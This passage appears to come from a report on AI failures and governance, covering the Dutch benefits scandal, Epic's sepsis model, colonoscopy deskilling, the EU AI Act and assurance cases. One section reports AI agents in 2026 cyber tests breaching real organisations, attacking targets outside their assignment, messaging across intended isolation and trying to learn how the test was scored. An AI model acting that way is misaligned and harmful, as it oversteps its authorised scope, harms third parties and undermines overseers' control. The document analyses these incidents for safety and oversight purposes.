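The audit also depended on the city's cooperation. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The staff could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results, but the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

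### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam stopped after a short pilot, but the Dutch tax authority pursued parents for years. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Officials treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. They also used a risk classification model that, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate.

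A high score could bring a family to an official's attention, but the law and how officials applied it determined what happened next. Under an all-or-nothing reading of the rules, parents who could not account for a small part of their own contribution to the childcare bill could lose the entire benefit. For example, a mother who received €9,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her share might have to repay the full €9,000.

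A first parliamentary committee had established what happened but not how it could have happened, which a second committee then investigated (Dutch House of Representatives, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*). The second committee's first conclusion was that wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending legislation had laid the basis for much of the misery (Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024). Its chair, van Nispen (2024), said in a speech that all three branches of the state had been blind. The committee also blamed the media for contributing to a climate of suspicion (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

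This is the clearest case of a failure in the setting where a model was used. An unbiased model would have spread the accusations more evenly, but parents would still have had to repay far more than they owed. If the authority had asked only for the amount paid in error, far fewer families would have been ruined, although a biased model would still have discriminated.

A map with a narrow boundary would have missed the repayment rule, because the rule applied only after the model had run. STPA would probably have found it, since "the authority demands the whole benefit back because of a small mistake" is a straightforward unsafe control action. But finding it might not have helped. Many of the ministers and members of parliament who could change the rule wanted to be tough on fraud. Even if a hazard analysis shows that innocent families will suffer, such people may decide that the risk is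 acceptable, or that the families are not innocent.

The state still cannot say exactly whom it harmed. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) relayed a report by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said about 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, and said it could not reach a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. When the compensation scheme began, officials widely assumed that the records of letters to parents were incomplete, so the government decided to believe parents who said they had not received a letter. This was understandable after years in which officials had wrongly disbelieved parents, but it makes the number of people compensated a poor count of the victims.

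### Epic's sepsis model

The model itself was a much bigger part of the problem with a system for predicting sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Doctors need to treat sepsis early but often cannot tell whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

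*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how often the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The study found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

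The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the tool issued an alert for nearly one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. In 1,000 hospitalisations, 70 patients would have sepsis and the tool would issue about 190 alerts, but only 23 of those alerts would be correct. The tool therefore misses about two-thirds of sepsis cases, the same proportion that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

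Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. It also dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can do well by recognising sepsis that a doctor has already recognised. When the Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted, the AUC fell to 0.63. Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

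Every hospital that installed the model got the same weakness, which supports the model-centred view, but the weakness originated in billing offices and doctors' orders. Someone drawing a control structure could have found it by asking how the software detects sepsis, since it relies on a doctor having already acted on the condition. Epic knew this, but the hospitals may not have, because the model was proprietary. A hospital could have discovered the poor performance without a map by testing the model on its own patients, as Michigan did.

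Results from later tests varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and reports an AUC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the new version to its own past patients. The new version did better than the old one at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The table shows how the new version performed when the researchers set the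 alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Laboratory speed also mattered, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients developed sepsis within that hour with no blood count available, so the model could not have helped them however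 good it was.

Even with the new version, staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. The study was not designed to show whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the new version, more than 100 organisations were still using the old one and so still had its weakness.

### Endoscopists after the software arrived

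A model can also weaken the skills of the people who use it, even when it works as intended. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in randomised trials doctors find more adenomas with it than without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who have used such software perform when it is off.

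Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software to help doctors find adenomas and then switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies without the software and in 25.3% of those with it. Comparing only the two later groups would suggest that the software helped, although both rates were lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore overstate the benefit of such software.

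The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a sudden loss of skill for other reasons seems unlikely. But Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre UK that this increase in workload might explain the decline, as Science Media Centre Spain (2025) reports. The centres with the best results beforehand also declined most, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

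*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial has since failed to find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software, as reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period and 27.2% after it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with anything from a decline of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

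The two studies may not contradict each other. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the final measurement, but the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, the danger would be greatest in a clinic that depends on the software and loses it for a day.

A map could have included deskilling, because the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of it in its 2019 guidelines, two years before the Polish centres introduced the software. But nobody had measured it. A clinic that took the warning seriously could have kept some days without the software and tracked the results, as the Polish centres were able to do because they were taking part in a trial.

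### Models that left their tests

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed failures in environments that they controlled and used to test models before or after release. Some of these tests measure whether a model can break into computers, and they are supposed to run in isolation so that the model can attack only simulated targets.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Meta gave the same kind of explanation for its own disclosure. On this account, the fault was in the test setup, because a model told to attack whatever it finds on a network is following its instructions even if the company has connected that network to the outside world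 by mistake.

The explanation is incomplete, though. A security consultant who realised during an exercise that she had entered a stranger's network would be expected to stop, even if her employer had given her the wrong address. The model's share of the blame depends on whether it had enough information to recognise that the target was real. A developer also has some interest in blaming the configuration, which is usually easier to correct than the model.

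OpenAI's case is harder to attribute to configuration alone. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It judged that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored. The failed isolation was a fault in the test setup, but the agents also pursued a goal that nobody had given them.

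In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI withheld it from every customer, treating the weakness as one the model would have wherever it was used.

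The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models faced the same conditions, the setting can't explain why one did this more than four times as often. Nobody was hurt because all the targets were simulated.

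A hazard analysis of these tests would have been fairly easy to begin. STPA requires the team to consider what happens if an agent goes beyond its task, even when a barrier is supposed to contain it, and to ask who would notice. Feedback reached OpenAI slowly. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. An analyst could have asked beforehand how soon OpenAI would notice, without predicting that hundreds of agents would cooperate.

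### What a collection of incidents leaves out

In each of these cases, it is easy to name a question that would have exposed the weakness, but before the event it would have been one of many. A team that applied all 24 of Wolters's vulnerabilities to Smart Check could claim to have predicted almost any failure. To show foresight, a team would have to write down beforehand which few weaknesses it considered most serious, and later count the warnings that were not followed by a failure as well as those that were. The endoscopists' 2019 guideline shows that somebody raised the concern in advance, but people remember such warnings mainly when something seems to confirm them.

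The cases are also unrepresentative. The benefits scandal led to parliamentary inquiries because it harmed tens of thousands of people. The public knows about Smart Check because Amsterdam answered a records request immediately, whereas the same journalists had fought for over a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. An organisation that looks for problems and publishes what it finds may therefore appear worse than one that doesn't look for them.

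Failures caused by a model and failures caused by its setting may not be equally visible, which matters for the dispute over which is to blame. Suppose that 100 systems fail because of the model and 100 because of the setting. Outsiders hear about 40 of the failures caused by the setting, since people who lose their benefits complain and go to court, but only 5 of those caused by the model, since a slightly inaccurate score is rarely noticed. A researcher who collects all 45 incidents will blame the setting for 89% of failures, although the true share is half. In medicine the error could go the other way, because researchers can rerun a model on old records but can't repeat the conversations that took place on the ward.

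The researcher also cannot estimate how often systems fail, because a collection of incidents does not include the total number of deployments. The same 45 incidents could come from 10,000 deployments or from 300. Nobody writes a report about a model that has sorted applications for five years without a problem. A collection of incidents can show that a type of failure is possible and sometimes how much damage it does, but not whether it is common.

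Comparisons are more useful than single incidents for separating the effects of a model from those of its setting. The sepsis study of 2026 ran both versions of the model on the same patients, so the new version's better results must come mostly from the model. The differences between the four health systems may come partly from the model as well as the setting, because each system had adjusted the new version to its own patients.

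## Governance and assurance: where a map of vulnerabilities can be used

A hospital that mapped its use of Epic's sepsis model might have noticed that doctors were already treating some of the sepsis cases the software detected. This finding would have helped patients only if someone had been required to act on it. Laws, standards and audits can create that duty, but they bind different organisations, and some cover much more of the setting around the model than others.

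### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and supplies it under its own name, from its deployer, which uses it. Epic would be a provider, and a hospital using its software would be a deployer. A bank that builds its own models is both. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits.

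In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. The core requirements remain the same, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

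| Part of the Act | Who must act | Lifecycle stage | Applies from | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Providers of high-risk systems | Design onwards, with regular updates | December 2027 or August 2028 | The application and its foreseeable use and misuse |
| Duties of use (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Operation | December 2027 or August 2028 | Staff, input data, monitoring and incident reports |
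| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Before first use, with updates | December 2027 | The work process, affected groups, human oversight and complaints |
| General-purpose models (Chapter V) | Providers of the models | Development, release and afterwards | August 2025 | Mainly the model; for the most powerful models, also large-scale risks from their use |

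A provider's hazard analysis would fit naturally under Article 9, but the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A company that sold alert software to banks could add a check for renumbered business codes. It could not change a bank manager's target for closed alerts, though it could warn in the instructions that rushed analysts will miss errors.

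Article 26 covers more of the setting in which a system is used. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. The analyst at Bank B, who had to check a list of customers without proper tools or guidance, lacked the support that Article 26 requires. However, the article does not apply to that case, because choosing who receives a marketing email is not a high-risk purpose.

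Article 27 comes closest to requiring a map. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, the people it may affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A public body must also enter a summary of its findings in an EU database. Citizens should learn more from that summary than from Avola's entry in the municipal register, which gives only a "Yes" for each risk assessment. But the article doesn't require anyone to add up complaints and look for a common cause, the gap that de Troya and colleagues found.

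### Systems that fall outside the high-risk rules

Annex III includes credit scoring but excludes the detection of financial fraud, and it does not list a bank's search for money laundering. The model that led the bank to restrict the tea importer's account is therefore probably not high-risk, even though it can leave someone without money for rent. If the bank later fed the model's flag into a credit model, the credit model would be high-risk. Avola can also leave someone without money for rent, but it may be outside the Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

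Older systems can also be exempt. According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A new database code, a smaller team of reviewers or a higher target for closed cases would not normally count as a design change, yet changes like these led to several of the vulnerabilities that Wolters described.

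Organisations will find it harder to avoid the rules by having a person sign off on decisions. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, whether a system is high-risk depends on how much it actually influences an employment decision, so having a person formally decide is not enough to take it out of that class. An employer could measure this influence much as Green and Chen did in their bail experiment, by comparing the decisions of recruiters who see a ranking with those of recruiters who don't.

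### What else the Omnibus changed

Bank A's data scientists wanted to test their model for ethnic bias, but their privacy office would not let them use data on ethnicity. The Omnibus (official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) gives providers and deployers of AI systems in general an exceptional right to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. One reason for the right, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that deployers' actions can also cause bias.

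Bank A could now make a much better case to its privacy office. It would still have to obtain the data, since banks do not usually ask customers about their ethnicity. The new article also does not require anyone to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk class, so a bank that prefers not to know does not have to check.

Another change concerns information that gets lost between companies. Suppose a recruitment agency turns a firm's general document-sorting tool into one that ranks job applicants. The agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The firm must now tell the agency about the tool's known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing where the agency needs this to comply. The agency can use both to build its map. But the firm has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its tool into a high-risk system. An agency that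 ignores this condition will lack the information, and so will anyone who investigates on behalf of a rejected applicant.

The Omnibus also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. White & Case describe the new duty as supporting the development of that understanding, which reduces a company's legal risk if an individual employee knows too little. A company can meet this duty by offering a course, even if its analysts cannot interpret a score afterwards.

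### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training content and give information to companies that build on the models. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also test these models, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

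The Act covers risks from the use of such models, not only from their weights and outputs, but the provider has to assess uses it mostly cannot see. It can test whether a model follows instructions hidden in an email, but not whether a particular bank has allowed the model to send account details. Someone at the bank has to add that information, but Articles 26 and 27 do not oblige anyone there to do so if the bank's use isn't high-risk.

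The Omnibus's new ban on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent divides responsibility between providers and deployers more deliberately. According to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, the ban takes effect on 2 December 2026. Providers may not supply a system intended to produce such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers may not use a system to produce them. The recitals suggest safeguards in the model, such as cleaned training data and training to refuse, as well as filters, abuse detection and a way for people to report images.

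Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the EU does not expect a model to detect whether the person depicted consented. Providers of tools intended to make intimate images must therefore arrange for users to collect and demonstrate consent. But the EU kept duties for the model's developer, who can make such images harder to produce.

### American frameworks and audit rules

In the United States, the best-known framework for drawing such a map is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation records the system's purpose, the setting and laws it will operate in, the limits of its knowledge, the skills its operators need, how people will oversee it, the risks from other companies' components, and the likely effects on people.

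NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers much more than the model, and its 2024 supplement on generative AI also covers risks that arise across several organisations. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A bank could still map the same weaknesses after such a revision. But a bank can also ignore the framework without breaking the law, and the framework does not give outsiders a right to see the map.

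The Biden administration issued binding guidance on AI to federal agencies in 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it in 2025 but kept much of the approach. The guidance organises oversight around use cases, the specific tasks for which an agency uses AI, so agencies do not treat a model as safe or unsafe everywhere. An agency that uses one language model to summarise press releases and to help decide disability claims has two use cases, and only the second is likely to need extensive safeguards.

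Audit rules often define their subject narrowly because an auditor needs something to measure. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

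Suppose recruiters then interview every man who passed but only half of the women who passed. They interview 30% of all the men and 12% of all the women, a ratio of 0.4, while the ratio for the tool is still 0.8. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit that uses data from other employers, whose applicants may be quite different. The law requires the employer to publish a summary of the results but sets no minimum ratio.

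The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services, and to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits can be broad, because the auditor has reason to examine how people use a recommendation algorithm and how the company handles their complaints. That breadth also makes the results harder to compare between companies, because no single figure summarises them.

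### Why an organisational weakness has no CVE number

The whole map would not fit into CVE, the system that security teams already use widely to report vulnerabilities. A CVE record identifies a product, the affected versions and the flaw. In the case of the renumbered business codes, the bank's weakness is that one department can change the meaning of data without telling another. There is no product to name, and the database's version number would be irrelevant, because the same program is harmless at a bank where departments tell each other about such changes.

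A CVE record is useful because thousands of users run the same software and can install the same fix. The bank's weakness calls for a new rule for its IT department, which only the bank can introduce. Publishing the weakness might help a launderer who wanted to register under a low-scoring code, and the bank could fix it without waiting for a vendor.

Other banks could use the general pattern, which is that the owner of a database may change a field that somebody else's model depends on. Security specialists have a separate catalogue of recurring types of flaw, the Common Weakness Enumeration, and an equivalent for organisations would look much like Wolters's list of vulnerabilities. Musser and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI arrange to share information about threats. They also suggest that the problems may be as much social as technological, and most of their recommendations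 concern processes, culture and awareness. Their workshop took place in July 2022, before companies began to connect language models to email and payment systems on a large scale.

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. These reports can reveal organisational causes, but only after the harm has occurred. The bank's interdepartmental problem could exist for years without causing a reportable incident.

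### From a map to an assurance argument

An organisation can use a map of vulnerabilities to identify what might go wrong, but it needs an assurance argument to persuade people that it has dealt with those problems. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out such arguments in an assurance case, which *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) describes as claims, arguments and evidence that together show that a system meets given requirements.

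To turn one entry of a map into such an argument, a team can restate the hazard as a constraint, name someone who can enforce it, collect evidence that it holds, and decide which observation would reopen the question. The last step is necessary because evidence collected in January may be out of date by June. The table works through one entry for the invented bank and includes objections a sceptical reviewer might raise.

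| Part of the argument | The bank's entry | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The bank restricts accounts because it misreads customers' business codes | The bank's list of losses leaves out innocent customers, so nobody gives the hazard priority |
| Constraint | No code may change its meaning until the model team has confirmed that the model and the analysts' screen will read it correctly | An emergency procedure lets IT staff skip the confirmation |
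| Responsible party | The head of IT can block a change, and the head of the alerts department can suspend new restrictions | The bank rewards the head of alerts for cases closed, so suspending restrictions is costly to that person |
| Evidence | A year of database changes matched with confirmations, and a drill in which a tester secretly swaps two codes in a copy of the system | The change log omits work by an outside supplier |
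| Monitoring trigger | Each day, software compares the codes of selected customers with what the bank knows about their businesses; a mismatch suspends restrictions that depend on the codes | The selected customers leave the bank and nobody replaces them |

The drill is better evidence than the log because it tests whether anyone would notice a change that bypassed the procedure. If every recorded change in the log has a matching confirmation, that shows only that staff followed the procedure for the changes they recorded.

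How reliably the trigger works also depends on which customers the bank checks. Suppose it checks 100 customers chosen at random. If a renumbering affects 5% of customers, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But if it affects only tea importers and currency dealers, who make up 0.5% of customers, the chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The bank would do better to check at least one customer with each code. It would then be certain to detect the swap, provided that IT changes those customers' records along with everyone else's.

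The finished argument supports only the claim that the bank is unlikely to restrict accounts because of changed codes, and will notice quickly if it does. It doesn't show that the model is accurate or that analysts read its output critically. Those claims need separate arguments, and the model's test results would be evidence in the argument about accuracy.

Some developers and researchers argue in safety cases that an advanced model cannot do serious harm because it lacks the necessary skills. If this is true, the argument covers every customer that uses the model, whereas a bank's argument about its own database covers only that bank. But testers may overlook a skill, and the next version may gain new ones. The argument also doesn't help with systems such as Epic's sepsis model, where the danger was that the model could do too little.

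### E-LENS

Zhou and Chen use STPA to build assurance cases for ethical principles. Their platform, E-LENS, is based on user requirements, evidence and validation. A company that supplies an AI system answers questions and provides evidence. Independent experts comment on each answer, and the company revises the answer until the experts accept it. A regulator then checks the result and can send it back. The platform marks accepted answers in green and the others in red, and produces a report at the end.

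In Zhou and Chen's transparency example, one loss is that the system's choices can no longer be explained in a way that all users understand. A corresponding hazard is that an explanation is wrong, and one possible cause is that the developers used unsuitable data to generate explanations. Zhou and Chen derive the constraint that the system must not provide a wrong explanation, then translate it into requirements, each with a method of checking it. For instance, the system must display how faithful its explanations are, meaning how well they reflect what influenced the output, and an algorithm evaluates this. A reviewer can trace each requirement back to the loss it is meant to prevent, which is an advantage over an unexplained checklist.

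However, several of their losses are missing documents, such as records of how developers trained the system. A rejected job applicant cares about the job, and the missing record matters to her mainly because without it she may be unable to challenge the decision. Some hazards also nearly repeat the losses. For example, the hazard listed for the loss of training documentation is that nobody obtained it. Calling every gap a loss makes the table easy to fill in, but it also makes it harder to work out which gap matters most.

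The choice of stakeholders may explain this. Zhou and Chen list suppliers, administrators, regulators, validators, people who rely on the system to make decisions, and the general public. Job applicants have no category of their own. The public can see the assurance case but does not appear in the diagram of what the main parties need from each other. The control diagram for transparency covers how a model is built, so it would not show that a recruiter never opens the explanations.

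Zhou and Chen apply E-LENS to software that shortlists job applicants and say this demonstrates that the approach is effective. The case study explains how a company would answer the questions and how the reviewers would respond. It does not report how many problems they found, whether the company corrected them or what happened to any applicants. E-LENS is a detailed design for connecting a hazard analysis to evidence, but that connection has not yet been shown to make hiring fairer.

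### Proposals to start from the harm

Critics of model-centred regulation want policymakers to begin with a harm and work backwards to everyone who could help prevent it. For intimate images made or shared without consent, a map would include people who compile training data, developers of image models, makers of "nudifying" apps, the payment services those apps use, websites that host the images and search engines that lead people to them. Each could help in a different way. In 2024, for example, several American companies voluntarily committed to remove nude images from some training data or to limit payment services for businesses that produce abusive images.

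Regulators could assign responsibilities using four qualities that the regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal identified in 2009: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. A model developer has the technical capacity to filter outputs, but an organisation that works with victims is better placed to judge what counts as abuse. Such organisations already share digital fingerprints of reported images, so many platforms can remove copies without each building its own database. This method recognises known images but generally not newly generated ones, so it cannot replace safeguards in the model.

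These critics also argue that companies should not be left to assess their own risks, and that governments should pay for outside expertise and shared infrastructure. They think deployers should concentrate on the harms of their particular use instead of every risk that AI might pose. That would make a map much more manageable for a small hospital, which cannot judge whether its language model could help someone attack a power grid.

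Working backwards from a harm is less useful when nobody knows what the harm will be. Testers who discover that a new model can break into computer networks have started with a capability rather than a harm. Ignoring their result would make little sense, even if nobody has yet mapped the system in which someone will misuse the model. Dividing the work among many organisations also risks the complacency about shared responsibility that a Dutch supervisor described to Delfos and colleagues.

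Dobbe made a related proposal in February 2025. Experts were still drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and he saw it as one place to add what product safety standards leave out. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on these standards, which mostly prescribe technical measures. Dobbe argues that such measures will never be sufficient, because safety depends on the setting, and that large technology companies would benefit if one standard could certify a model for every use. He also cites research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, on the industry's dominance of the bodies that write the standards. He objected that the Code's drafters had put technical and non-technical measures in separate working groups.

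His brief makes a general case without proposing clauses, so it is hard to tell how much of it was adopted in the final Code, published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter commits developers of the most powerful models to assigning responsibility for risks at every level of their organisation and promoting a healthy risk culture. These commitments are closer to a control structure than a list of model tests would be. But the Code binds only developers that sign it, and the hospital or bank is outside their organisation.

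### Cost, paperwork and the power to act

Many companies think the existing rules are already too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and regards the Omnibus as mostly cosmetic because it gave more time without fixing the problem. The EU conceded in the recitals that compliance was more burdensome than expected, and blamed late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. These delays would make compliance expensive even if the rules themselves were sensible.

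Whether a map is worth its cost depends on the system. Suppose an analysis takes 200 hours at €80 an hour, or €16,000, and each wrongful restriction costs the bank €40 in staff time. The map pays for itself if it prevents 400 of them. In the earlier screening example, better review prevented nearly 3,000. However, nobody has shown that mapping reliably leads to improvements like that, and the €40 excludes the cost to customers who cannot pay their staff. That cost is the better argument for a legal duty to map, because the bank has less reason to count it. For Bank B's marketing emails, an hour's discussion would probably be enough.

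Staff could also treat a mandatory map as a form to fill in as quickly as possible. The Omnibus may encourage this, because it has the EU's AI Office prepare a questionnaire for Article 27, including through an automated tool, and lets deployers reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment. Reuse avoids duplicate work, but a data protection assessment may contain little about overloaded staff or complaints that change nothing. A regulator could make empty answers harder to give by asking for specifics, such as the latest date on which someone overruled the system and what happened next. It could also visit the office to check a few answers, which would mean more work for the regulator without adding to the work of honest deployers.

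A deployer can test a proprietary model on its own past cases without seeing the weights, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's. A developer that cannot see how customers use its product can ask them to report errors and state in the contract what it will do with the reports. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require providers to supply instructions and monitor their systems after release, and deployers to pass on information about problems. None of these measures works well once a developer has published its weights and no longer knows who the users are.

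The objection about power is the hardest to answer. In one of Reinmund and colleagues' workshops, staff discussed problems but had no time left to plan remedies. The Dutch tax authority's officials could have accurately mapped how a small mistake led to a ruinous repayment, but parliament would still have had to change the law. Naming a responsible person helps only if that person has a budget and the authority to stop the system. The AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems have authority, but it cannot give a caseworker the power to change legislation.

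An organisation can at least require a written decision about every serious weakness, with a deadline, and send unresolved ones to its board or supervisor. A manager who accepts a risk would then have to sign for it. This might lead managers to repair more weaknesses, or to leave the most embarrassing ones off the map. A supervisor who wanted to prevent such omissions would need another source of information, such as customer complaints or protected reports from staff.
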